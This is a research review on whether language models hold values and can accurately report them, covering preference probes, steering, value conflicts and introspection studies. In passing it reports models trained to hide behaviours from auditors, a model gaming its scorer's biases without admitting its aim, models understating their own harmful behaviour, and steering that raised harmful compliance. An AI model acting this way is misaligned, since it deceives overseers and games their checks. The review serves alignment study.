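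In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) provide some evidence that the preferences a model shows in its choices have little effect on the quality of its work. They estimated utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

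The models could have done better work, because when they were told directly to make an effort, their work won 76.8% of comparisons. They also took the sponsor into account, since their work got worse when the sponsor would fund something harmful. If a value is a lasting disposition to favour some outcomes, these rankings seem to be narrow values at best, because they affect what a model picks from a list but not how hard it works for what it picked.

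### Pushing on a preference

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between tasks such as a mathematics problem and a short story. They used the choices to estimate utilities for 6,000 tasks and fitted a probe to 4,000 of them. On new tasks, the probe's scores correlated with Gemma's utilities at 0.87, where 1 would be perfect, and with Qwen's at 0.94. On topics left out of the probe's training data, the correlations fell only to 0.83 and 0.87.

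The probe might still have been detecting popular kinds of task, so Gilg and colleagues fitted a similar probe to a separate model that only encodes text. That probe predicted less well. They also used prompts such as "You adore cheese" to change the models' preferences while keeping the tasks the same. The change in the original probe's scores for tasks about cheese closely matched the change in the models' choices, with a correlation of about 0.95.

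They then steered Gemma by adding the direction to its activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other. A change of 6% of the activations' usual size was enough to make Gemma choose the task with the added direction about 99% of the time, and swapping the addition and subtraction lowered this to about 1%. Random directions had no effect.

Yet Gemma's choices barely depend on this direction. When Gilg and colleagues removed it, 98–99% of choices stayed the same, whereas removing a random direction left between 75% and 96% unchanged. Gemma may have other ways of reaching the same choice, or one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a part to matter. Either way, an agent that tried to remove a preference by deleting the direction a probe found would probably keep making the same choices. Steering also had side effects. A 5% push along the same direction, applied to the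 whole text, raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%.

A language model can also play characters, or personas, whose preferences differ from those of its usual helpful assistant. Gilg and colleagues prompted Gemma to play six, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character who enjoys suffering. The evil character's utilities correlated with the assistant's at −0.15, so a probe that tracked only the assistant's preferences should have done no better than that on the evil character. The assistant's probe reached a weak but positive correlation of 0.24. It also scored harmless replies above harmful ones for the assistant, and the reverse for the evil character. Steering along the assistant's direction moved the six characters' choices from about 5% to 95% on average, and could make the evil character choose helpful tasks.

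So one direction serves several personas, at least when a prompt creates them. The sharing is incomplete, because each probe's predictions lean towards the persona it was trained on. Results are mixed when the character is trained into the weights. In a small Llama model, the original model's probe beat the comparison for all eleven trained characters. In Qwen, probes barely carried over between the assistant and a trained sadist (−0.10 one way and 0.05 the other).

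Steering also failed in Qwen. In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, the largest shift in its choices was about 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma, even though Qwen's probe was more accurate. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen's design may be the cause, because it sends each input through only some of its parts. Until someone successfully steers a model with this design, Gemma is the better evidence that a probe can find a preference the model acts on, and the Qwen result is a reason not to assume that every accurate probe has found one.

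### Values in competition

A model's preferences between tasks are weak evidence of what it does when two of its learned values conflict. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) studied conflicts among ten values in five models. For example, a request for a way to knock down a wasp nest tonight sets helpfulness against avoiding harm. The model received written instructions on which value to put first, and another model scored from 0 to 100 how well the reply preserved each value. The difference between the two scores measures how far the reply favored one value over the other.

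A researcher could fit a separate probe to every pair of values, but Che and Wu wanted to know whether the pairs have something in common. They found a single direction shared by many pairs and gave each value *i* a position λ_*i* along it. The predicted margin between two values is then

*m*_*ij* = (λ_*i* − λ_*j*) · *z*

where *z* is how far the model's current activations lie along the shared direction. Suppose the fitted pairs place honesty 0.4 above autonomy and privacy 0.3 above autonomy. Honesty should then be 0.1 above privacy, even if nobody has collected any examples of honesty conflicting with privacy.

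To test this, Che and Wu left out one pair at a time and predicted when a reply would break the stated priority. Given one reply that broke it and one that kept it, the method ranked them correctly 69% to 81% of the time on average, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. They also steered one model, Qwen2.5-7B, along directions built without examples from the pair being tested. Reversing the steering moved the judged margin by an average of 42.8 points, compared with 59.0 for directions fitted to the pair itself and 3.2 for random directions.

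The method worked best for conflicts involving helpfulness or autonomy. It was weaker where two protective values conflicted, such as fairness and privacy. When Che and Wu used only ten pairs to predict the rest, they got the order wrong for both honesty and privacy and fairness and privacy. Privacy appeared in just one of the ten pairs, so its estimated position depended entirely on that comparison. In the example above, an error of 0.2 in privacy's position would be enough to put it above honesty. The shared direction may mostly separate doing what the user wants from holding back, and capture few finer distinctions. Removing a direction for refusal left most of the predictive power intact, so the shared direction is not simply refusal.

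A probe trained with written instructions might be detecting an explicit priority instead of a learned one. But Che and Wu's probes still worked on requests without those instructions. Before the model began its reply, the probes ranked replies correctly 73% to 79% of the time, while a classifier given only the text performed close to chance. This suggests that the activations carry some of the model's own learned priorities, although Che and Wu say they have not identified the mechanism by which the model normally settles a conflict.

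### When the goal does not turn up

The blog post *Searching for Goals* describes an unsuccessful search for a goal inside an agent with about 5 million weights. The agent had been trained by reinforcement learning to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game in the style of Minecraft, in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. If the agent represented its current goal in its activations, changing that representation might make it pursue a different goal.

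Linear probes predicted the agent's likely goals accurately, but probes given only the game screen's contents did just as well. In Craftax, a player's surroundings and possessions usually make it clear what to do next, so there was no sign that the agent also stored a goal. Steering along the probes' directions did not make it pursue other goals.

Changing the weights worked better. The experimenter trained the agent further with a new reward, such as one for killing cows, while discouraging large changes to its weights. He then copied only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to do as well on the new reward as the retrained one.

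The copied weights show where training changed the network, but not where the old goal was. They may only strengthen a reflex to attack any nearby cow, without giving the agent a plan to find one. *Searching for Goals* calls the results inconclusive on this point, and notes that the method may not work for goals unlike those the agent met in training. Mazeika and colleagues also changed a model's preferences without locating them. They trained a small Llama model on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6% on new questions. B's training on made-up pairs of washing machines would work in the same way.

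### The score and the formula

The direction that Gilg and colleagues found in Gemma resembles one of agent A's scores for a washing machine more than the formula behind it. It indicates how much the model favours a task at that moment, and under a different persona, different tasks score highly along the same direction. The lasting disposition lies in whatever turns a task and a prompt into a score, which the probe does not reveal. Steering is like adding ten points to one machine's score. A would then buy that machine, but A's formula would still contain a −3.

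This puts learned values somewhere between explicit and implicit. Gemma's score seems nearly explicit in Dennett's sense, since steering shows that later parts of the network respond to it. The trade-offs that produce the score look tacit, like the calculator's arithmetic. If explicitness depends on how much work a reader must do, as Kirsh thought, the score is fairly explicit to a researcher who already has a probe, and the trade-offs are much less so. Such a score is missing for the Craftax agent.

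The researcher can use thousands of recorded choices, a copy of the activations and a procedure for fitting the probe to write "Gemma prefers this task" and reason from it. Gemma's later layers respond to the same activations, but that alone does not give Gemma a premise. By Cummins's standard, Gemma no more knows its preference in this way than the rubber band knows its rule. The direction can affect what Gemma says, since steering moved its stated willingness to do tasks from 0 to 12, above the scale's intended maximum of 10. Separate experiments are needed to test whether models report their learned preferences accurately and whether a model can notice or control its own activations.

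An agent with the right tools could also run a probe on a copy of itself. It would then have the researcher's description and could use it as a premise. If B did this, it would get a score for every machine in the shop, but it could not tell from the scores alone whether it was avoiding noise or weight.

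## How accurately language models report values they learned from examples

If B could talk, the easiest way to find out whether it avoids noise or weight would be to ask it. Language models can describe their own preferences, but their answers may come from what they have read about AI or about people's tastes. Researchers therefore train a value into a model using examples that never describe the value, so that the training gives the model no answer to repeat when they ask what it values.

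### Models that learned to take risks

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 500 questions that each offered a safer and a riskier option, such as $50 for certain or a 50% chance of $100. The questions avoided words such as "risk" and "chance". They then fine-tuned one copy each of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B to always pick the riskier option, and another copy of each to always pick the safer one.

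They then asked the models about themselves in seven ways. Asked to describe its attitude to risk in one word, the risk-seeking copy of GPT-4o answered "bold" 54% of the time, "aggressive" 23% and "reckless" 20%. The risk-averse copy always answered "cautious". GPT-4o without the training most often answered "balanced" (34%) or "cautious" (29%). In one indirect test, they told the models that risk-seeking agents answer in German and risk-averse ones in French, then asked what photosynthesis is. The risk-seeking copies answered in German more often than the risk-averse copies did. This comes fairly close to Cummins's condition for belief, because the model seems to use a fact about itself as a premise.

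After the risk-seeking training, the models were also more likely to say that other people, such as "my friend Lucy", take risks, though this effect was weaker than the change in how they described themselves. Betley and colleagues nearly eliminated the effect by adding questions about six other people, with ordinary answers, to the training data. The correction also worked for people who were not in those questions.

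### A familiar character or a new goal

Language models learn about many gamblers and daredevils from the text they are trained on. The training on examples may have pushed the model towards playing that kind of character, who would call himself bold. The model's report would then be true, but it would come from what the model had learned about such characters, and the model might not accurately report a value that no familiar character holds.

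In an experiment described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers produced the risk-seeking choices by adding a single trained vector to the model's activations, and the model still described itself as risk-seeking. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* presents this as a sign of introspection. The result seems to fit the other explanation equally well, since a vector that pushes the model towards "risky" could affect both its choices and its self-description.

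Betley and colleagues give a better reply in their second experiment, which uses a word game called Make Me Say. One player tries to get the other to say a codeword without saying it first or revealing the aim. The game is obscure enough that current models could not state its rules. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on conversations in which the first player won, and cut each one off just before the other player said the word. If the codeword was "bark", many of the conversations might drift towards trees, but none would contain the word.

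Ten models trained this way scored above 0.9 on questions asking them to identify the codeword, such as by choosing it from a list of 100 words. They scored lower on questions about their goal, such as which of two games they had learned, but still clearly higher than GPT-4o without this training. When asked to write a program that recognizes messages from their own conversations, they mentioned "bark" in about 60% of the programs.

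This makes the familiar-character explanation less plausible, because no stock character is known for wanting people to say "bark". But a person who steers conversations is a familiar character, and a model that has talked about trees at length might pick "bark" from a list by association, without any knowledge of its goal. In one control, however, the models rated a conversation in which the user said "bark" as closer to their goals than one in which the user never said it. Association with the word alone would not explain that difference.

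Betley and colleagues also gave some models two codewords, one for the model itself and one for a character called Quanta-Lingua. The models could usually say which codeword belonged to whom. They had more trouble when a tempting wrong answer was available, such as "RingBot" for the codeword "ring". In those cases, they gave the correct answer a probability of 0.40 when it was Quanta-Lingua, but only 0.18 when it was "you". Betley and colleagues suspect that models have preconceptions about themselves that interfere, but none about Quanta-Lingua. An agent that already has a description of itself may be slower than a stranger to notice that it has a new value.

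The results were weaker for behaviour that depends on a hidden trigger. In one version, the codeword depended on whether a made-up region code in the user's message began with 392 or 718. Betley and colleagues asked the models whether their behaviour depended in an unusual way on some feature of the message. The models answered "yes" with an average probability of 0.95, but models trained on the same data with no link between the codes and codewords did so with a probability of 0.75. Most of the tendency to say yes therefore did not come from a real trigger.

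None of the models could report the trigger. This may be an instance of the "reversal curse", in which a network that has learned to produce B when given A often can't produce A when given B. The models had learned which word to aim for when given a code, but not which code went with a word. Such an agent might suspect that it sometimes acts on a different value but be unable to say when.

### Preferences that common sense cannot supply

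In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ruled out familiar characters more thoroughly by choosing the preferences at random. They invented 100 shoppers, each with one kind of decision to make, such as Macbeth, who was choosing a condo. Every option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and they assigned each shopper a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. Macbeth was therefore as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each shopper, but never showed the models the weights.

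They then used new choices to estimate the weights each model was applying. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned the preferences well. In separate conversations, where they could not look back at their choices, the models stated how heavily they weighed each attribute. The stated weights correlated with the applied ones at 0.54 and 0.50. When models without the fine-tuning answered the same questions, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense explains almost none of the accuracy.

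With a correlation of 0.54, the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the applied weights. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half the shoppers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the best known result for people, about 0.80.

The training also improved reports about 100 new shoppers whose preferences nobody had trained into the models. The correlations for these shoppers rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. This looks like the more useful result, since experimenters did not instill most of the values that an agent might want to revise. But random weights did not determine these preferences, so common sense could also explain the accurate reports. For example, the assumption that Jean Valjean would want a cheap cereal could guide both a model's choices for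 him and its report that price matters to him, even if the model had no information about how it chooses.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Fine-tuning on choices might instead give a model the preference and, as a side effect, a separate tendency to describe that preference correctly.

### When the choices come before the report

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on models whose internals they could examine. One of their characters is Gregor Samsa, who is choosing between washing machines. The score he gives a machine *x* is

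U(*x*) = Σ *p*_*i* · (*x*_*i* − min_*i*) / (max_*i* − min_*i*)

Here *x*_*i* is the machine's value on attribute *i*, min_*i* and max_*i* are the ends of that attribute's range, and *p*_*i* is the weight. The fraction puts every attribute on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sum runs over five attributes. Suppose only two matter. Noise runs from 40 to 80 decibels and has a weight of −100, and price runs from $200 to $1,200 and has a weight of −50. A 50-decibel machine at $900 scores −100 × 0.25 − 50 × 0.7 = −60. A 60-decibel machine at $300 scores −100 × 0.5 − 50 × 0.1 = −55, so Gregor buys the louder machine.

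Each character has three lists of weights: the intended ones, those inferred from the model's choices, and those the model reports. Atkinson and colleagues compare them with two correlations:

decision performance = corr(inferred weights, intended weights)

faithfulness = corr(inferred weights, reported weights)

A self-report is thus faithful if it matches what the model does, whether or not the model learned what it was supposed to. The measure does not detect a constant error, however. If a model added 50 to every weight it reported, its measured faithfulness would not change, even though it would now report a weight of −50 on noise as 0, meaning indifference.

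Atkinson and colleagues trained models from the Qwen3 family on the choices of 100 characters. They used adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. In their main model, which has 32 billion parameters, the choices improved well before the reports:

| Saved copy of the model | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
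| Checkpoint 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At checkpoint 1,000, the model mostly chose as the characters would but gave a poor account of why. By checkpoint 3,000 its account was good, though nobody had trained it to give one.

Model size affected the reports but hardly affected the choices. Models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters all ended with a decision performance of about 0.9. Before any training, all but the smallest gave somewhat faithful reports, probably because common sense guided both their choices and their reports. Their reports lost this faithfulness as the models learned the random preferences, and only the largest model began to regain it. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended with negative faithfulness scores, meaning they tended to report roughly the opposite of what they did, which Atkinson and colleagues can't explain.

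It is unclear how general the lag is. The researchers chose the main model's settings from 15 random combinations, partly because those settings led to faithful reports. They found no lag in Google's Gemma-4. In some runs of the 31-billion-parameter version, the choices and the reports improved together, and in others the reports never became accurate. The early collapse in faithfulness also did not occur in the Qwen model when it could write out its reasoning before answering, although they checked this in only one run. The model may have used the extra text to think through some choices, much as B does when it tests itself on pairs of machines.

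### Where the preference is stored

A language model processes its input in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. To see which layers held the preferences, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from one layer after another and watched when the choices broke down. At checkpoint 3,000, the model depended on layers five or six places earlier than at checkpoint 1,000. They suggest that a model can report a preference only if it is stored early enough for later layers, which can already put things into words, to use it.

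The researchers tested this idea on a model with 14 billion parameters and 40 layers, which had learned the choices but could not report them. When they trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more accurate. Training fewer weights might have explained the improvement, so they also tried training only the later layers, but faithfulness stayed around zero or below. This is better evidence than the comparison of checkpoints because the researchers controlled where the learning happened instead of waiting for its location to change.

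### Testing for a shared cause

A faithful report might still be accurate for the wrong reason, as when Valjean's cereal choices and the report of them both come from common sense. Atkinson and colleagues call a self-report grounded if it comes from the same process as the behaviour it describes, and they reserve "introspection" for reports that are both faithful and grounded.

Their test for grounding estimates how much each part of an adapter contributes to the model's choices, and how much it contributes to its reports. If *d* is the list of contributions to choices and *s* the list of contributions to reports, then

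similarity = (*d* · *s*) / (|*d*| |*s*|)

where |*d*| and |*s*| are the lengths of the two lists as vectors. With only two parts, contributions of (3, 1) to choices and (6, 2) to reports give a similarity of 1, because the same parts matter in the same proportions. Contributions of (3, 0) and (0, 2) give 0. Nobody has to read the report, so the test would work even if the model answered in an unknown language.

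The researchers built 32 pairs of models, training both models in each pair on the same new character but starting one from checkpoint 3,000 and the other from checkpoint 1,000. The average similarity was 0.34 for the models started from checkpoint 3,000, whose reports were faithful, and 0.08 for those started from checkpoint 1,000, whose reports were not (95% interval for the difference, 0.16 to 0.36). In the faithful models, layer 38 mattered most for both choices and reports. In the unfaithful models, layer 38 still mattered most for reports, but layer 49 mattered most for choices. The unfaithful models' reports may have relied on the layer where the preference is usually stored, even though in these models it was stored elsewhere.

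These similarities are estimates, so Atkinson and colleagues also switched off most of each adapter, keeping only the parts that mattered most for one task, and tested the model on the other task. The faithful models needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

Every faithful model started from one checkpoint and every unfaithful model from another, so the gap could reflect some other difference between the checkpoints. Atkinson and colleagues partly address this by comparing 100 characters within checkpoint 1,000, where the correlation between similarity and faithfulness was only 0.197, with an interval that barely excludes zero. They also say the test can distinguish groups of models but not individual models. High similarity supports a model's report, but low similarity is not strong evidence against it, since a model can report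 accurately through a different mechanism. The study tested only preferences that were simple weighted sums and were learned in adapters, and why preferences move to earlier layers remains unexplained.

### Training models to describe themselves

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to make models better at describing what they have learned. They start with one model and fine-tune hundreds of copies, each with a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks. They then train a single adapter that makes every copy describe its own behaviour when asked. Finally, they attach the adapter to a copy they did not use to train it.

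The adapter was tested on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, all trained not to confess them. An AI investigator that could use the adapter and had ten guesses per attempt identified the behaviour in 59% of attempts, compared with 53% for the next best method. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 models described their hidden behaviour correctly at least some of the time.

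Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter brings out knowledge the models already have. In a 14-billion-parameter model, adding one trained vector at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. Larger models also benefited more. On new behaviours of the kinds used in training, the rate with the adapter rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion, while the rate without it stayed below 10% at every size.

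The adapter also often produces false descriptions, especially of behaviours that appeared in its training. It works less well when the value is already present before anyone makes the copies, as it would be for an agent like B. For two behaviours, the adapter's descriptions were correct 22% and 26% of the time when the behaviours were added later, but only 8% and 10% of the time when they were in the original model from the beginning.

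Another test used a model trained to exploit 52 biases in the program that scored its answers. With the adapter, the model reported exploiting 16 of them, up from 2 without it, but its reports never mentioned that it was trying to get high scores. A person might likewise list a dozen things he does to impress his colleagues without saying that he cares about status. He would need to be able to describe that value to revise it.

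### Values that nobody planted

Models are much worse at reporting behaviour they already had. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often 12 models behaved in certain ways under different conditions, such as how often they gave up a correct answer in different school subjects when the user objected. They also asked each model to predict its own rates. Across nine sets of tests, the predictions correlated with behaviour at only 0.04. Showing the models the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28.

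Larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better at describing themselves, though the data don't rule out a small improvement. The one effect of naming the model was that models reported about 15 percentage points less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

One reason these results are so much worse than those for planted values may be that fine-tuning on thousands of similar choices creates something unusually prominent in the network. Blandfort and Pawar also point out that a rate is a fact about many occasions, and the network need not represent it while handling any one of them. A model may yield more often on law than on physics without containing any representation of that difference.

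Models do better at explaining a particular choice. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had eight versions of four models choose between options such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. A formula fitted to the earlier choices predicted 80.4% of new ones. The attribute that the model named as most important matched the formula's decisive attribute in 61.0% of cases. Some mismatches may be errors in the formula, which got about a fifth of the choices wrong. The models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, so their explanations were far from random.

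Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found a gap like that of the manager who believes in equality but is slower to link women with leadership. GPT-4 did well on direct tests of bias. When a question did not give enough information to judge between people, for example, it said so 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues then gave eight models an adaptation of the Implicit Association Test, in which the model writes one of two group words next to each item on a list. An earlier version of the study, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), gives the score as

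bias = N(a, A) / [N(a, A) + N(a, B)] + N(b, B) / [N(b, A) + N(b, B)] − 1

where N(a, A) is the number of items stereotypically linked to group a that the model paired with group a, and so on. In one answer, GPT-4 paired "girl" with five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" with five sciences and two humanities subjects. That gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43, where 0 is unbiased and 1 is the maximum.

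The eight models showed biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes. They also tended to make decisions that matched these associations, such as having Ben lead a management workshop and Julia a wedding workshop. These models date from 2023 and 2024, but *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports average scores of 0.45 for ChatGPT-4o and 0.47 for DeepSeek-Chat on a medical version of the test.

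GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black", but this association does not establish that it values white people more. "Black" also has negative meanings unrelated to race, as in "black mood" and "black market", and the bias was smaller when the models sorted African names. A model may also know a stereotype without favouring anyone. The decisions are better evidence of a value, although they also forced a choice, between two people. Even so, someone relying on GPT-4's answers to the direct tests would not have expected either result.

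### What the lag means for detecting and describing a value

If B were like the Qwen model at checkpoint 1,000, it would already be buying quiet machines but could not yet say that it cared about noise. If asked why it chose them, it might give the reasons most shoppers give, and it could not tell from its answer that they were wrong. So an agent learns little when it asks itself whether it has a value and finds that it doesn't. It is more likely to detect a recently acquired value by looking at what it chooses.

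An agent might also detect a value before it can describe it. The models with a hidden trigger were somewhat more likely than the others to report that their behaviour depended on something unusual, but they could not identify the trigger. Such a suspicion may be enough to make an agent test itself, though an agent with a similar false alarm rate would often find nothing.

A wrong description could do more harm than none. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters tended to report the reverse of their preferences. If B were one of them, it might conclude that it liked noisy machines too much and train itself to avoid noise, which it already avoided too much. Even the faithfulness of 0.83 at checkpoint 3,000 may not be enough for a precise revision. At that level, the reported weights rise and fall roughly with the real ones, but B needs to know the ratio between its weights for noise and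 price if it wants to double that ratio.

Waiting for a better description also has a drawback, because the training that made the Qwen model's reports accurate kept changing its choices. By the time the model could describe its preferences accurately, they differed slightly from those it had at checkpoint 1,000. Blandfort and Pawar found a similar problem when they fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models became better at predicting what was in the records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before the training.

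Some models' self-descriptions change along with their behavior. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) covers models that became broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning on trivia or code. The models described themselves as more harmful, and their descriptions moved back towards normal when further training made them safer. These shifts were clear after the trivia training and weaker after the code training. Harmfulness is a broad trait with a familiar name, unlike Gregor Samsa's five weights. An agent may be able to tell that it has become worse before it can say which trade-off has changed.

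## Whether self-reports come from the value or from inference

If B correctly says that it cares about noise, it might have inner access to whatever steers its choices, or it might have inferred this as an observer would, from the machines it has bought and from what buyers usually want. Atkinson and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by comparing the parts of a network that produce choices with the parts that produce reports. Psychologists can't make this comparison in people, and they have argued about the same question since the 1970s.

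### Reasons people invent

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their choices. In its best-known example, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when the researchers suggested it.

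Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices with theories about what would plausibly cause them. These explanations are right when the plausible cause is the real one. A woman who says she bought a washing machine because it was cheap is probably correct, but her neighbour would have guessed the same, so her answer doesn't show whether she inferred the reason. The stocking experiment is more informative because position influenced which pair people chose, and people don't usually think of position as a reason to like a stocking.

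*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the usual reading of the study is wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. One could say, for instance, that each shopper knew which pair she liked, and that introspection was never supposed to tell her why. This may be a good defence of introspection, but it doesn't help someone who wants to revise a value. To stop favouring whatever is on the right, a shopper has to know that her choices depend on position.

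### Predicting one's own test scores

In 2014, Adam Hahn and three colleagues asked participants to predict their scores on Implicit Association Tests about five social groups before taking them. The predictions were accurate, even though participants' stated attitudes matched their scores poorly. This was surprising because psychologists had long assumed that people could not report their implicit attitudes.

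Accuracy here means predicting which groups will show more bias, so a participant can do well even while underestimating every score. *Awareness and Calibration* used the same method for attitudes to baked goods. The median participant's correlation was 0.59, but the mean was 0.41 because some participants did much worse.

People generally know which groups attract prejudice, so participants might have predicted what most people would score. Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022), in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, checked this using five tests of gender stereotypes. Participants' predictions matched their own scores better than the predictions of randomly chosen others did, and better than the typical pattern of scores did. *Awareness of implicit attitudes revisited*, a meta-analysis of replications in Canada, the United States and Germany, also found that people had insight into their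 own attitudes beyond knowing what is typical.

People know something about themselves that strangers don't, but they might have learned it by watching themselves. The philosopher Jules Holroyd holds that people have only this "observational" awareness of their implicit attitudes. *A Patchier Picture Still* replies that Hahn's participants predicted behaviour they could not have observed, because they had not yet performed it. The reply seems weak, because people can predict new behaviour from past behaviour they have observed. A man who has crossed the street to avoid dogs all his life can predict that he will be slow to pair dogs with pleasant words, even if he has never taken such a test.

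A better test gives people a new attitude, so they have no history with it to draw on. Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris did this with 4,448 participants in *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes*. They moved each participant's explicit and implicit attitudes in opposite directions, so that someone might say she liked a new person but respond as if she didn't. If she had access to her implicit attitude, she should be able to predict it. Instead, participants' predictions were either unrelated to their implicit attitudes or accurate only when their two attitudes agreed.

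*Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined* reports eight experiments of this kind with 6,794 participants. On average, the predictions moved in the direction of the explicit attitudes, not the implicit ones. Predictions and implicit scores were moderately associated (0.35) among participants whose explicit and implicit attitudes agreed, but barely associated (0.06) among those whose attitudes disagreed.

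This is the strongest evidence that people infer their implicit attitudes, mostly from their explicit ones. But the experiments changed implicit attitudes much less than explicit ones (0.22 against 0.59), so participants had less to notice. Someone who has feared dogs since childhood feels her stomach tighten when one approaches, and she may have a kind of access to her attitude that a participant with a weak new association lacks.

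### A model predicting itself

With language models, researchers can give the observer nearly the same information as the subject. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) used this in *Looking Inward* to look for privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that others lack. They asked a model questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" about prompts it was not answering at the time. They then gave it the prompts separately to see what it did.

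Before fine-tuning, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. On new kinds of task, Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at around 35% after 10,000 examples.

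The models could also predict, to some extent, how often they would give each answer. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. When asked to predict the second letter of its answer, it should then say "a" 70% of the time. Binder and colleagues had trained the models only on single most likely answers, yet models trained to predict themselves came closer to the right proportions than models trained to predict each other.

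They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed how GPT-4o answered other prompts too, but they gave it no new examples of predicting its own behaviour. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. If the model had been relying on a memorized self-description, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour better. On questions about whether it would choose an option with a certain ethical slant, such as the more wealth-seeking one, its predictions matched the new behaviour 76% of the time and the old 24%.

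Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might internally produce "Fuji" and then read off the "u". This would give it real inner access to a choice, but not to the value behind it. To learn that it favours wealth, the model would still have to predict many of its choices and look for the pattern, much as B does with washing machines. The method also stops working for longer behaviour. The models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, and they could not detect biases towards certain opinions in their own answers.

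### Near twins as observers

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways. Llama may predict its own behaviour better than GPT-4o does because any model's answers to questions resemble the behaviour of similar models, and Llama is more similar to itself than GPT-4o is. A fair test would use an observer nearly identical to the model it predicts.

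They tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, where one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. A model's real preference between sentences S₁ and S₂ is the difference in the log probabilities it gives them:

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The researchers also asked the model which sentence was better and measured how strongly it favoured one answer over the other (ΔMeta). If models introspect, a model's ΔMeta should match its own ΔDirect better than it matches a near twin's. Some of the models were near twins that differed only in the random numbers that training started from.

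The models answered most of the grammar questions correctly, but their answers correlated only weakly with their own probabilities, at no more than 0.25. The answers correlated just as well with the probabilities of a nearly identical model. The result was the same when the models chose between two words to continue a text, including nonsense texts with no right answer.

A near twin is a demanding comparison because a model that simulates itself will also predict its twin well, so its advantage can show only in the few cases where the two differ. Binder and colleagues' altered GPT-4o answers part of the objection, since its predictions fitted the altered model better than the original, even though the two were closely related. However, Song and colleagues did no fine-tuning, and Binder's models could hardly predict themselves without it, so the ability may exist only in models trained to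 use it.

### Thermometers and cached beliefs

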